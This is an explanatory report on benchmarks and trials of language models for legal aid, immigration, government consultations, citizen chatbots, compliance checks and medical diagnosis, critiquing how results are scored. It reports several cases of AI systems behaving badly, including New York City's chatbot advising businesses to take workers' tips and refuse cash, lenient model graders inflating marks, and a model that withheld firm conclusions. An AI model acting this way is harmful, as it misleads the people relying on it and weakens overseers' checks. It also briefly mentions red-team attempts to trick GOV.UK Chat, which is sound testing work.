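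Law also changes over time, and the clearest evidence of how models handle this comes from US immigration, where the rules have changed quickly. Vals AI built *Immigration Bench* with the Talent Mobility Fund. It has 262 expert-written questions from the perspective of seven kinds of people, such as international students and employers. Each model talks with a simulated person and is scored against a rubric. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of 25 models, meeting 75.44% of the criteria on average, but it met all of them on only 26.3% of the questions.

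The models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law but 7.3% on rules from 2025 and 2026. Vals AI also counted the criteria that at least one of the 25 models had met. These made up about 93% of the whole test, so an adviser who merged many models' answers could in principle cover most of what the experts wanted, though she would also have to remove the errors. For the recent rules, the share was only about 29%. Most of that knowledge wasn't in any of the models, so switching models would not have supplied it.

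Web search helped most on employers' questions, raising the average score by 10.4 points. Without it, no model knew about a March 2026 change in how the immigration authorities enforce the rules on I-9 forms, which employers use to check that new staff may work in the United States. Even with web search, the best model met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. Some of the material is hard to find because it is scattered across several agencies' policy memos, immigration courts and the experience of practising lawyers.

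The average also does not show which users get poor answers. On questions from people with temporary protection from deportation, such as DACA recipients, who arrived as children, the best model met 63.9% of the criteria. A mistake could harm these users far more than it would harm an employer. Models that asked more questions earned credit for gathering facts but did not give better legal guidance, much as in Singapore.

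Vals AI concludes that no model performs well enough for anyone to trust it with immigration guidance. That is a reasonable warning for someone who would rely only on a model's answer. It doesn't settle whether a supervised service should use a model, which depends partly on who checks the answers.

### Finding help nearby

Models were weakest at referring people to local services in a November 2026 test by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, which Vals AI lists as the Access to Justice Benchmark on its *Qwen 3.8 Max* page. According to EconoTimes, the published results are based on 252 scenarios set in six US states. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 played the person seeking help. Models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts.

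The typical fault in the referrals was vagueness. Of the 23 systems, 21 included national legal directories in at least 70% of their final replies. A directory is a correct answer in a sense, but a tenant with three days left must still work out which of the listed programmes serves her county and takes eviction cases.

Vals AI set 80% of the criteria as the threshold for a dependable first contact, and no system reached it. Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest with 76.37%, although its lead over the next two was within the margin of error. However, a model could reach an overall threshold while missing most of the criteria on referrals. If referrals made up a fifth of the criteria, a model that met 40% of those and 90% of the rest would score exactly 80%. The office would do better to set a separate minimum for referrals.

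Porcaro's advice to judge a chatbot against the alternatives applies here too, and the alternative is often little or no help. According to EconoTimes, a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and that legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests.

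### When the document is wrong

Offices often deal with local and recent law by giving the model documents to work from. Those documents must be accurate, as the EU-law part of the study by Molfetta and colleagues shows. Their benchmark has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, such as by repealing it, extending its validity or making it obsolete. A model that overlooks these effects may apply law that is no longer in force.

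Each model answered the questions in three conditions: from memory, with the two relevant acts, and with altered versions of the acts. Another model altered the acts by changing dates, exceptions or the relationship between them, or by adding distracting material, so that the text suggested a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading. Guessing would score about 25%.

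| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Gemini's score rose 27 points with correct documents and fell 56 with altered ones. Altering a fifth of the text was enough to lower the score of GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the second model in the table, from 88.4% with correct documents to 35.7%.

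Molfetta and colleagues interpret this as models deferring too much to anything that looks authoritative, and consider the problem most acute in law. The claim about law is doubtful, because when they ran the same test with medical questions, four of the seven models did worse with altered medical documents than with altered legal ones. Most of the difference between the two fields comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which scored above 50% in medicine and below 14% in law.

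It is also unclear how sceptical a model should be of the documents it is given. If a document gives a plausible but false effective date for a regulation, a lawyer with nothing else to consult might be misled too. A model that relied on its training over the document would have passed this test, but it would also miss any change in the law made after that training. The models tested are older ones, a language model wrote the questions, and newer systems may be better at noticing contradictions. Still, the result is a good reason to check what goes into a document store, because a chatbot is likely to repeat last year's notice period if the office leaves it in its files.

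### How a tool produces a bad citation

Commercial legal research tools work in a similar way but search much larger collections. The tool turns a lawyer's question into a search, retrieves passages from a database of cases and statutes, and passes the highest-ranked ones to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.

Each step can fail. The right statute may not be in the database, or the search may rank a repealed version above the current one. The model may report a judge's summary of the losing side's argument as the ruling. It may also write a sentence from memory and cite whichever retrieved case seems closest, or make up a case.

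Search ranking seems to strongly influence which sources a model cites. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a web search tool called Keenable. On legal research tasks, 69% of the sources the model cited had come first in a search and 85% had been in the top three. The same combination scored only 44.2% on the legal tasks, so citing highly ranked sources did not ensure a correct answer.

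An invented case is the easiest of these errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. Citing a real case for something it doesn't say, which researchers call misgrounding, is more dangerous because the link works and the lawyer has to read the judgment to find the mistake. Thomson Reuters separates these two errors in its own benchmark, and also marks claims without citations and claims that rest on faulty reasoning. It distinguishes a source that partly supports a reasonable inference from one that gives no support because the real authority is elsewhere. These distinctions are useful to a buyer even if the vendor's scores for its own product need outside confirmation.

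The best-known test of such tools is *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, did so more often. The finding attracted wide attention because vendors had been advertising their products as free of invented citations. Some questions deliberately contained false premises, which made them harder than a lawyer's usual queries. The products have also changed since, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

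Newer tests give a better overall picture of these tools, but none directly updates those percentages. The October 2025 comparison with lawyers, described on Vals AI's *Industry Reports* page, used questions typical of private practice, so good results there are weak evidence of how well the tools handle eviction notices. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) points out that many retrieval tests generate questions automatically from existing judgments, for example by having a system predict which earlier case a judge cited. Lawyers search in their own words, so the benchmark pairs ordinary questions with Canadian case law.

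Outside testers have also begun to examine whole products. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes a test of LawNet AI, a question-answering service from the Singapore Academy of Law, under an assurance programme that IMDA helps to lead. The risks the testers prioritised included otherwise accurate answers that omit an important qualification, a fault that a check for invented cases would miss.

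### Counting invented citations in court

Some bad citations end up in court filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material that an AI system had made up, most often citations. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has kept growing. In *The Automation of Deportation?*, Browning (2025) discusses the problem as a leading risk of using generative AI in immigration cases, where a failed filing can be disastrous for the client.

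People sometimes quote the total as if it measured how often AI gets the law wrong. It can't, because a case reaches the list only after several other things have happened:

listed cases = N × p × u × d

Here N is the number of filings people prepare with AI, p is the share of drafts with an invented citation, u is the chance that the person leaves it in, and d is the chance that the court notices it and says so in a decision the database includes. Nobody knows any of the four with confidence.

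Suppose that in one year N is 100,000, p is 5%, u is 20% and d is 50%. The database gains 500 cases. The next year, four times as many people use AI, and better tools cut p to 2%. If u and d stay the same, the database gains 800 cases, even though the tools invent citations less than half as often. The count could also fall without any improvement in the tools, if judges stopped remarking on the problem.

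The list is better evidence about people, since every entry is a case in which someone filed a document without checking it properly. New entries appear regularly, which suggests that an office can't rely on telling users to verify the answer. A tenant who represents herself, for example, may have no access to a legal database and may not know how to look up a case.

### What a better model can fix

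Choosing a stronger model helps with general legal knowledge and reasoning. In Singapore, the best model without web search scored 16 points above the average, and on Immigration Bench almost 20 points separated first place from last. Developers are also tuning systems for legal work. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports that the system ranked first on Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's benchmark and achieved a top result on Legal Research Bench.

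A newer model isn't always better, however. Vals AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37.50% on Legal Research Bench, down from its predecessor's 46.15%, although it scored much higher than its predecessor on Vals AI's general index. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored only 25.96%, partly because it often gave no firm conclusion when the facts supported one. Training a model to be more cautious might reduce its wrong answers about speeding fines but leave more drivers with no answer.

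Other failures depend on the product built around the model, including its search tool, its document store, its check that a cited case exists, and any instruction to ask for the date of a notice before giving advice. The company that hosts the model might also matter. On one set of legal tasks, Kimi K3 scored 75.8% through its developer's own service and 60.6% through another provider. Those scores would fit 25 and 20 correct out of 33 tasks, so chance could explain much of the gap. The host is still worth recording when an office tests a product.

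Some information, such as a new policy memo, a local court's unwritten practices or the opening hours of a tenants' clinic, is in neither the model nor the product. Somebody has to record this information and keep it up to date.

The office can identify the kind of failure by varying what the model receives, as Molfetta and colleagues did. For example, if the state had just extended its notice period from three days to ten, staff could ask about the period with no documents, then with the new statute pasted into the conversation, then through the finished chatbot, and finally with the old statute left among the files.

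| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from memory, right with the new statute | Missing local data | Add the statute to the store |
| Wrong even with the new statute | The model | Try a stronger one |
| Right with the statute pasted in, wrong through the chatbot | Search or instructions | Repair the product |
| Wrong only when the old statute is in the files | Poor upkeep | Date the documents and remove old versions |

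One question proves little, so staff would need to repeat this with several dozen rules, preferably ones that changed recently. They should also include messages in which the tenant doesn't say when the notice arrived.

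## How are models tested for policy and government work?

The legal-aid office can check a chatbot's answer about a notice period against the statute. Suppose the state is considering lengthening that period, and 20,000 people have written in with their views. Officials might use a model to sort the letters, tell the public the current rule, check whether a landlord's standard notice complies with it, or draft advice on changing it. Testing a model on each of these jobs requires a different kind of answer key.

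| Job | What counts as correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting consultation responses | The labels a careful reader would give each response | Officials or researchers who read the responses |
| Answering citizens' questions | What the official guidance means for the person asking | The body that publishes the guidance |
| Checking a case or system against a regulation | The conclusion the law supports, with the right reasons | Legal experts, and ultimately regulators and courts |
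| Drafting policy analysis | Nothing agreed for the whole, though parts can be checked | Experts for the facts, elected politicians for the choice |

### Sorting consultation responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some of them attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to help analyse the responses. Consult proposes a list of themes from all the responses to each question, and officials edit the list. A language model then labels each response with the themes it mentions.

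To measure how well the labels match a human reviewer's, the team calculates an F1 score for each response and takes the average:

F1 = 2 × themes in common / (themes from Consult + themes from the reviewer)

If Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live trial of Consult, which used a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers divided the responses among themselves, checked Consult's labels and changed any they disagreed with. They left the labels unchanged on 60% of responses, and the average F1 was 0.76. Officials usually care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, so the team also compared rankings. Themes moved by about one place on average, but the top theme changed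 on the question the team used as its illustration. Consult counted 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

Consult was also poor at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. It applied the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers applied it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to record general hostility, but others marked arguments that the list didn't cover.

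A much larger trial followed in 2025, using a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits. According to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. When one person checked each response, 73% needed no changes and the average F1 was 0.816. When two people checked the same response, their labels were identical 65% of the time, with an F1 of 0.710. Incubator for AI concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process.

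The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. Both reviewers started from Consult's labels and edited them separately. If each changes 27% of the responses and they never make the same change, each agrees with Consult on 73% of responses, but they agree with each other on only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53%. Two people editing the same draft will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other, unless it has obvious faults that both correct in the same way. The result suggests that Consult made few obvious errors. It can't show which labels people would have chosen on their own, and the median review took only 19 seconds.

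The Department for Transport tested a similar tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute, in both ways. Its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.93 when reviewers corrected the tool's labels, but 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels. The tool found 90% of the themes on the reviewers' final lists, but 75% of those that people had produced independently. The two kinds of test used different consultations, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a department given a supplier's F1 score should ask whether the reviewers had seen the tool's labels.

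The department also reports that the tool and human readers agreed on over 92% of individual labelling decisions. Simple agreement is misleading here too, because most themes are absent from most responses. If a list has 15 themes and a typical response mentions two, a tool that assigned no themes would agree with the reader on 13 of the 15 decisions, or 87%. Better evidence for the tool is that, on questions two people had labelled, it generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

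Missing themes do more damage than wrong labels, because a model can't assign a theme that isn't on the list. The Department for Transport therefore advises officials to spend their time on the list of themes and treats a formal check of the labels as optional. The department estimates that the tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

Two models can organise the same public record differently even when neither makes obvious omissions. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models' average accuracy at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule ranged from 93% to 96% on 150 comments that people had labelled. But on average, Mistral's model sorted the comments into 137 themes and GPT-5.4 sorted them into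 237. Mistral's model was the most accurate of the four at identifying support and opposition, so its accuracy on that task did not show how coarsely it grouped the arguments.

On average, two different models had only 3% of their theme labels in common, compared with 13% for one model given differently worded prompts. Some of the mismatch was only in wording, because "food access" and "access to food" counted as different labels. When Najera and colleagues supplied a fixed list of 17 expert categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list hid these disagreements without resolving them, and suggest that officials read the comments on which models disagree. In a trial with 40 comments, a human annotator who saw the models' labels often chose a reading that none of the models had given. The evidence is weak because the trial had only one annotator, but the suggestion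 is easy to try.

### Answering questions about rules and benefits

The government has usually published the answer to a citizen's question about a benefit, which makes grading easier. The UK's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the guidance on the government's website. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two pilots. In one, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version, and in the other, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a mobile app.

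Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, so a reply that answers only half the question fails. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 questions in scope get a fully accurate answer, nine get a faulty one and 12 get none. The team says the faulty answers are often just incomplete, but the published figures don't count missing details separately from errors that could make someone lose a benefit.

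In the app survey, 73% of users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but there were only 45 responses, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way. The evidence on safety is stronger. People tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate reply, and every attempt failed.

Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for the chatbot's answers, including groundedness and factual accuracy, which are easy to confuse. An answer is grounded if it follows the pages the system retrieved, and factually accurate if its facts agree with GOV.UK as a whole, so an answer grounded in an outdated page can still be inaccurate. Each round of changes had to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. The service first released the chatbot in the GOV.UK app without publicity, on 26 March 2026, so that staff could watch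 how people used it. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced it in May.

The people who built GOV.UK Chat also evaluated it. An outside benchmark, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, instead tests general models without access to the GOV.UK website. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write 22,066 questions with expected answers. The questions were written in the style of online forum posts, and the age, income and region of the imagined person varied.

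A small model grades each reply by splitting it into separate claims and checking each one against the expected answer. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. The score is 2PR / (P + R).

Average scores for the 11 models ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 without worked examples. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so most of its replies matched the expected answer closely and a minority were very poor. No model declined to answer more than 1.4% of the questions. Users would therefore seldom get an outright refusal as a sign that a model lacked the answer, although the benchmark did not count warnings and disclaimers as refusals.

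There is some reason to doubt the automatic grades. Claude 4.5 Haiku came first with 0.87, yet its replies contained on average almost 17 more claims than the expected answers. If an expected answer has ten facts and the reply makes 26 claims, a score of 0.87 requires the grader to find support for 20 of those claims in the ten facts. The replies could be repeating themselves, or the grader may be too generous. Majithia and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with human ones on a sample of 100 outputs. They also warn that the expected answers go out of date as the website changes.

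Whether a person qualifies for a benefit is a better-defined question, because the rules determine the answer once the facts are known. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces *BeNYfits*, a benchmark that tests models on this question. The model is given a programme's rules and can question a user before it decides. For one training scheme, it has to find out whether the person is out of work, has registered for military conscription if required, and meets one of several further conditions, such as having been in foster care. The aim is to decide correctly in as few exchanges as possible.

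*Confidently Wrong* (2026) covers only the decision. Its tests include two requirements for British citizenship. Every model tested applied the requirement on knowledge of life in the UK without error. The English-language requirement can be met by several routes. The larger models again scored 100% on it, but GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, scored 48.8%. Two requirements are a small part of citizenship law, but a department that wants to save money with a smaller model still has reason to test it on rules with alternatives and exceptions.

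### New York's business chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with local rules. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, questioned it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which help pay the rent. It could not correctly state the minimum wage. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

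The reporters chose their own questions, so their findings can't be used to calculate an error rate. But these were basic rules, and a few dozen questions written by the agencies that enforce them would probably have exposed the problem before launch. A general benchmark would not have, because its writers would have no reason to include New York's law on cash. User surveys might also have missed it, because a landlord could be happy with the wrong answer about vouchers, and the tenant he turned away would never see the conversation.

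The city left the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City’s AI chatbot*). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called this "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*). Officials added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 they extended it to city services in general. In December 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the chatbot was still in its test phase and still not consistently accurate. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, then described it as "functionally unusable", and by 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

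### Checking a case or system against a regulation

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether the systems comply with the Act before putting them on the market. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help with this assessment. Companies rarely publish the documents that assessors use, so the team had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems, with instructions on whether and how each should break the law. The excerpts cover eight uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and five articles of the Act. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

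The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One of the six raters tended to be harsh and another lenient, and without those two the figure would have been 0.786. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. The benchmark treats the median, in this case 5, as the correct answer, so a model that rated the excerpt 1 would be four points off even though it agreed with one of the experts.

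Of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within one point of the median expert rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and 1.7% lower. That leniency is a concern for regulators because it lets violations through. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its other results.

Gemini's agreement with the median was 0.863, which doesn't show that it is more reliable than the experts, because the median of three ratings is steadier than a single rating and the two agreement figures use different formulas. The task was also easier than a real assessment, in which the assessor may have to read source code, interview staff and work out which articles matter. Other tests measure knowledge of the Act rather than the ability to apply it to a system's documents. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory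 Ready?* (2026), for example, is based on a question-and-answer challenge that the company regenold funded.

Deciding a dispute and giving reasons is harder still. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes about public contracts, and the office that supports it wanted to know whether models could help its members. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the Chamber's 2025 qualifying exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions for up to 100 points, then have two hours to write a judgment in a fictional case for up to another 100. They need at least 50 points, and a judgment with a fundamental error fails regardless. GPT-4o, used as a marker, graded generously. The models did not take the final interview and, unlike human candidates, could search statutes, commentary and past decisions.

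| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70 | 8 | 85 |

Claude's multiple-choice score is low because usage limits meant it could submit only 30 answers in time, and 20 of those were right. The examiners had hoped that anyone with access to the law would score more than 90 points.

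All three judgments failed, both for too few points and for fundamental errors. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave each model 0 points out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28. GPT-4o also ranked the models in a different order, and its marks were only five points apart from best to worst, compared with 29 for the examiners. The examiners admitted that some of the texts had looked professional at first glance, which may also have raised GPT-4o's marks.

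The models did far better on narrower tasks. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues had them extract details such as the filing date and the fee paid from 101 cases, and GPT-4.1 was correct about 98% of the time. A tribunal could use such extraction to prepare files for a human to check. Each model wrote only one judgment, and all the models are now old, so the exam marks are weak evidence about current models.

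### Why policy analysis is hard to score

Benchmarks of "policy analysis" mostly test whether a model understands existing policies. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) has 1,000 items for each of three tasks: finding and interpreting a clause, proposing a solution, and judging compliance. Its developers generated the questions from official documents in two languages, marked the passages that support each answer, and used an LLM judge for part of the scoring. *PolicyLLM* (2026) introduces PolicyBench, which covers Chinese and American policy. Both papers report that models their developers trained did well on the new tests, which may partly reflect practice on the same kinds of task. A proposal that fits the source document can also score well even if it is bad policy.

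Such tests leave out judgments about values, like those in the debate over notice periods. Two advisers might agree that ten days' notice instead of three would prevent some evictions and cost landlords a week's rent in other cases. One recommends the change because losing a home is so harmful. The other opposes it because small landlords might stop letting to people with poor credit. A rubric that marks one recommendation as correct depends on a judgment about how much each harm matters. *PolicyLLM* acknowledges that policy work requires value-sensitive judgment as well as factual knowledge.

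The facts also change, so a new study of evictions or a sudden rise in rents can make last year's reference answer wrong. The outcome of advice is also hard to judge. The state can adopt ten days or keep three, but nobody sees what would have happened under the option it rejects. Tenants may have a bad year even after good advice, or the legislature may amend the proposal until it no longer resembles what the adviser recommended.

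Someone who favours testing could reply that advisers spend most of their day on work that can be scored. Experts can list the laws and studies that a briefing on tenancy notice periods must include, then count how many a model finds and check whether each supports the claim it is cited for. Landlords' and tenants' groups can each judge whether a summary states their case fairly. Forecasts can be scored once the outcome is known, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A model that gives a 70% chance that eviction filings will fall next year scores 0.09 if they fall and 0.49 if they don't. A model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

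It makes sense to test the parts of policy work separately, because a briefing with invented studies is bad whatever the reader's values. But a model could do well on every part and still leave out the best option, such as paying the rent arrears of tenants who face eviction. Forecasts of a policy's effects can't be scored if the legislature rejects the policy. A high score on POLIS-Bench or PolicyBench also doesn't show that officials who use a model make better decisions, and there is very little direct evidence on that question.

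A department could test models by giving experienced officials with different political views a mix of briefings from models and colleagues, without saying who wrote which. The law professors compared answers for students in much the same way. The department would learn which briefings officials find more useful, but not which would lead to better policy.

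## What happens when tests use real records and real users?

Medicine has more evidence than law or government about how models perform in real work. Hospitals keep detailed records that can be turned into test questions, and medical researchers routinely run randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. The best models answer about 99% of questions correctly on MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, but they score lower on many tests that use hospital records. In one large trial, people who consulted a model made no better decisions than people who mostly searched the web.

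### From exam questions to health records

MedHELM, the medical version of HELM, starts from a list of what clinicians do. When Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) designed it, about 64% of evaluations of language models in health care covered only licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records. The team drafted 98 tasks, asked 29 clinicians to review them, and after 107 comments expanded the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories, including writing discharge instructions and assigning billing codes. HELM took its original tasks from a conference programme, so MedHELM's list is much closer to what users need.

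MedHELM tests models on these tasks with 35 benchmarks. Seventeen already existed, the team adapted five from older datasets, and 13 are new. Twelve of the new ones use health records. Real records contain shorthand, ambiguities and contradictions that exam questions seldom have. Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, and 35 benchmarks can't represent all 121 tasks.

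The nine models in the 2025 study are now out of date, but their scores show how much results can vary within one profession.

| Category | Benchmarks | Range of the models' average scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
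| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

A hospital that wanted help with billing would have learned little from a 99% exam score. The gap between 99% and 0.53–0.63, though, reflects differences in scoring as well as difficulty. On the billing benchmark, a script compares the model's list of diagnosis codes with the correct list. Language models grade most of the notes and messages to patients, and they may give higher scores than a script would. Bedi and colleagues attribute the high scores on notes and messages to the tested models' skill with language, and both explanations could be true.

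The overall winner depended on how the team combined the results. DeepSeek R1 had the best mean win rate, 66% against 64% for OpenAI's o3-mini, but o3-mini had the best average score, 0.77 against 0.75. The two measures can rank models differently because win rates ignore the size of each win. A hospital choosing between these two would have done better to look at the categories it cared about, since DeepSeek R1 led on messages to patients and o3-mini led on clinical decisions.

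### How far to trust the jury

Thirteen of the benchmarks ask for free text, which a jury of three language models grades with rubrics. Bedi and colleagues checked the jury by comparing its grades with clinicians' on 56 answers. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, slightly above the clinicians' average agreement with one another, 0.43. The team concludes that the jury is a valid substitute for clinicians.

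The evidence is too thin for that. The 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, which ranges from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement and contains the whole interval for clinicians (0.30 to 0.59). The results also differed between the two sets of answers. On answers to health questions, the jury's agreement was 0.63 and the clinicians' was 0.52. On clinical notes, the jury's agreement was 0.31, lower than both the clinicians' 0.46 and the 0.45 from a crude measure of word overlap.

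Before calculating agreement, the team rescaled each rater's scores to have the same average and spread, which removes any difference in strictness. A jury that gave every answer two points too many would get the same agreement score as a perfectly calibrated one. The check therefore supports using the jury to tell better answers from worse ones, but not treating 0.85 for clinical notes as a measure of how good the notes are. The check would miss a fault like GPT-4o's inflated marks on the Polish tribunal exam.

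Bedi and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to the whole suite cost at most $43 to generate, while the jury's grading of them cost up to $772.

### Newer models on open tests

Fourteen of MedHELM's datasets are private, partly to protect patients, so outsiders can't repeat the full test. For *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) instead assembled 30 public benchmarks and tested 61 models on them. They ranked the models separately on tasks with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations, and on open-ended tasks that LLM judges graded.

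Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the checkable tasks but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the checkable tasks and first on the open-ended ones. A hospital that picked a model by its exam-style results could therefore have ended up with mediocre explanations. Judges' bias towards models from their own company may have contributed to the reversal, since OpenAI's GPT-5 mini helped to grade nearly all the open-ended tasks and OpenAI models took the top two places. But a Google model was often the second judge, and Gemini still did poorly.

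Some of the questions are still hard for models, which averaged 0.83 on a test of public-health knowledge but only 0.24 on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. These averages include many small models, and the leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in the study, so they are a poor guide to the best score possible now.

A model's accuracy depends on the kind of question as well as its difficulty. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early because it determines which dangerous conditions they test for.

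### Diagnosis one step at a time

Researchers have also tested models on the incomplete information that doctors start with. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* describes a test using the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, at three stages of their care. The earliest records often held little more than vital signs and a short note by staff. An OpenAI model from 2024 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The lead over the better physician amounts to only about nine patients, so its size is uncertain. The records were real, but the model's answers did not affect any patient's care.

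Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced stronger results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, has to gather the facts of each case itself. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a program called an orchestrator simulates a panel of clinical experts working together on the case. The system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then orders tests, reads the results, revises its list of possible diagnoses and orders more tests if needed.

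| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures, from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), are among the best evidence that models can do expert work. The system had to gather evidence as well as interpret it, and its advantage wasn't limited to unusual cases. The comparison was also fairer than in an earlier version of the study, because the physicians could look things up. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the fairer comparison it is 2.3 times as accurate, which is still a very large lead.

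Some of the gain comes from the orchestrator rather than the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model alone diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly and ordered tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% with tests costing $2,397, or 85.5% when it could spend almost as much as o3 had. The orchestrator also raised the accuracy of models from several developers by 11 percentage points on average. A hospital that bought one of those models without the orchestrator should not expect the same results.

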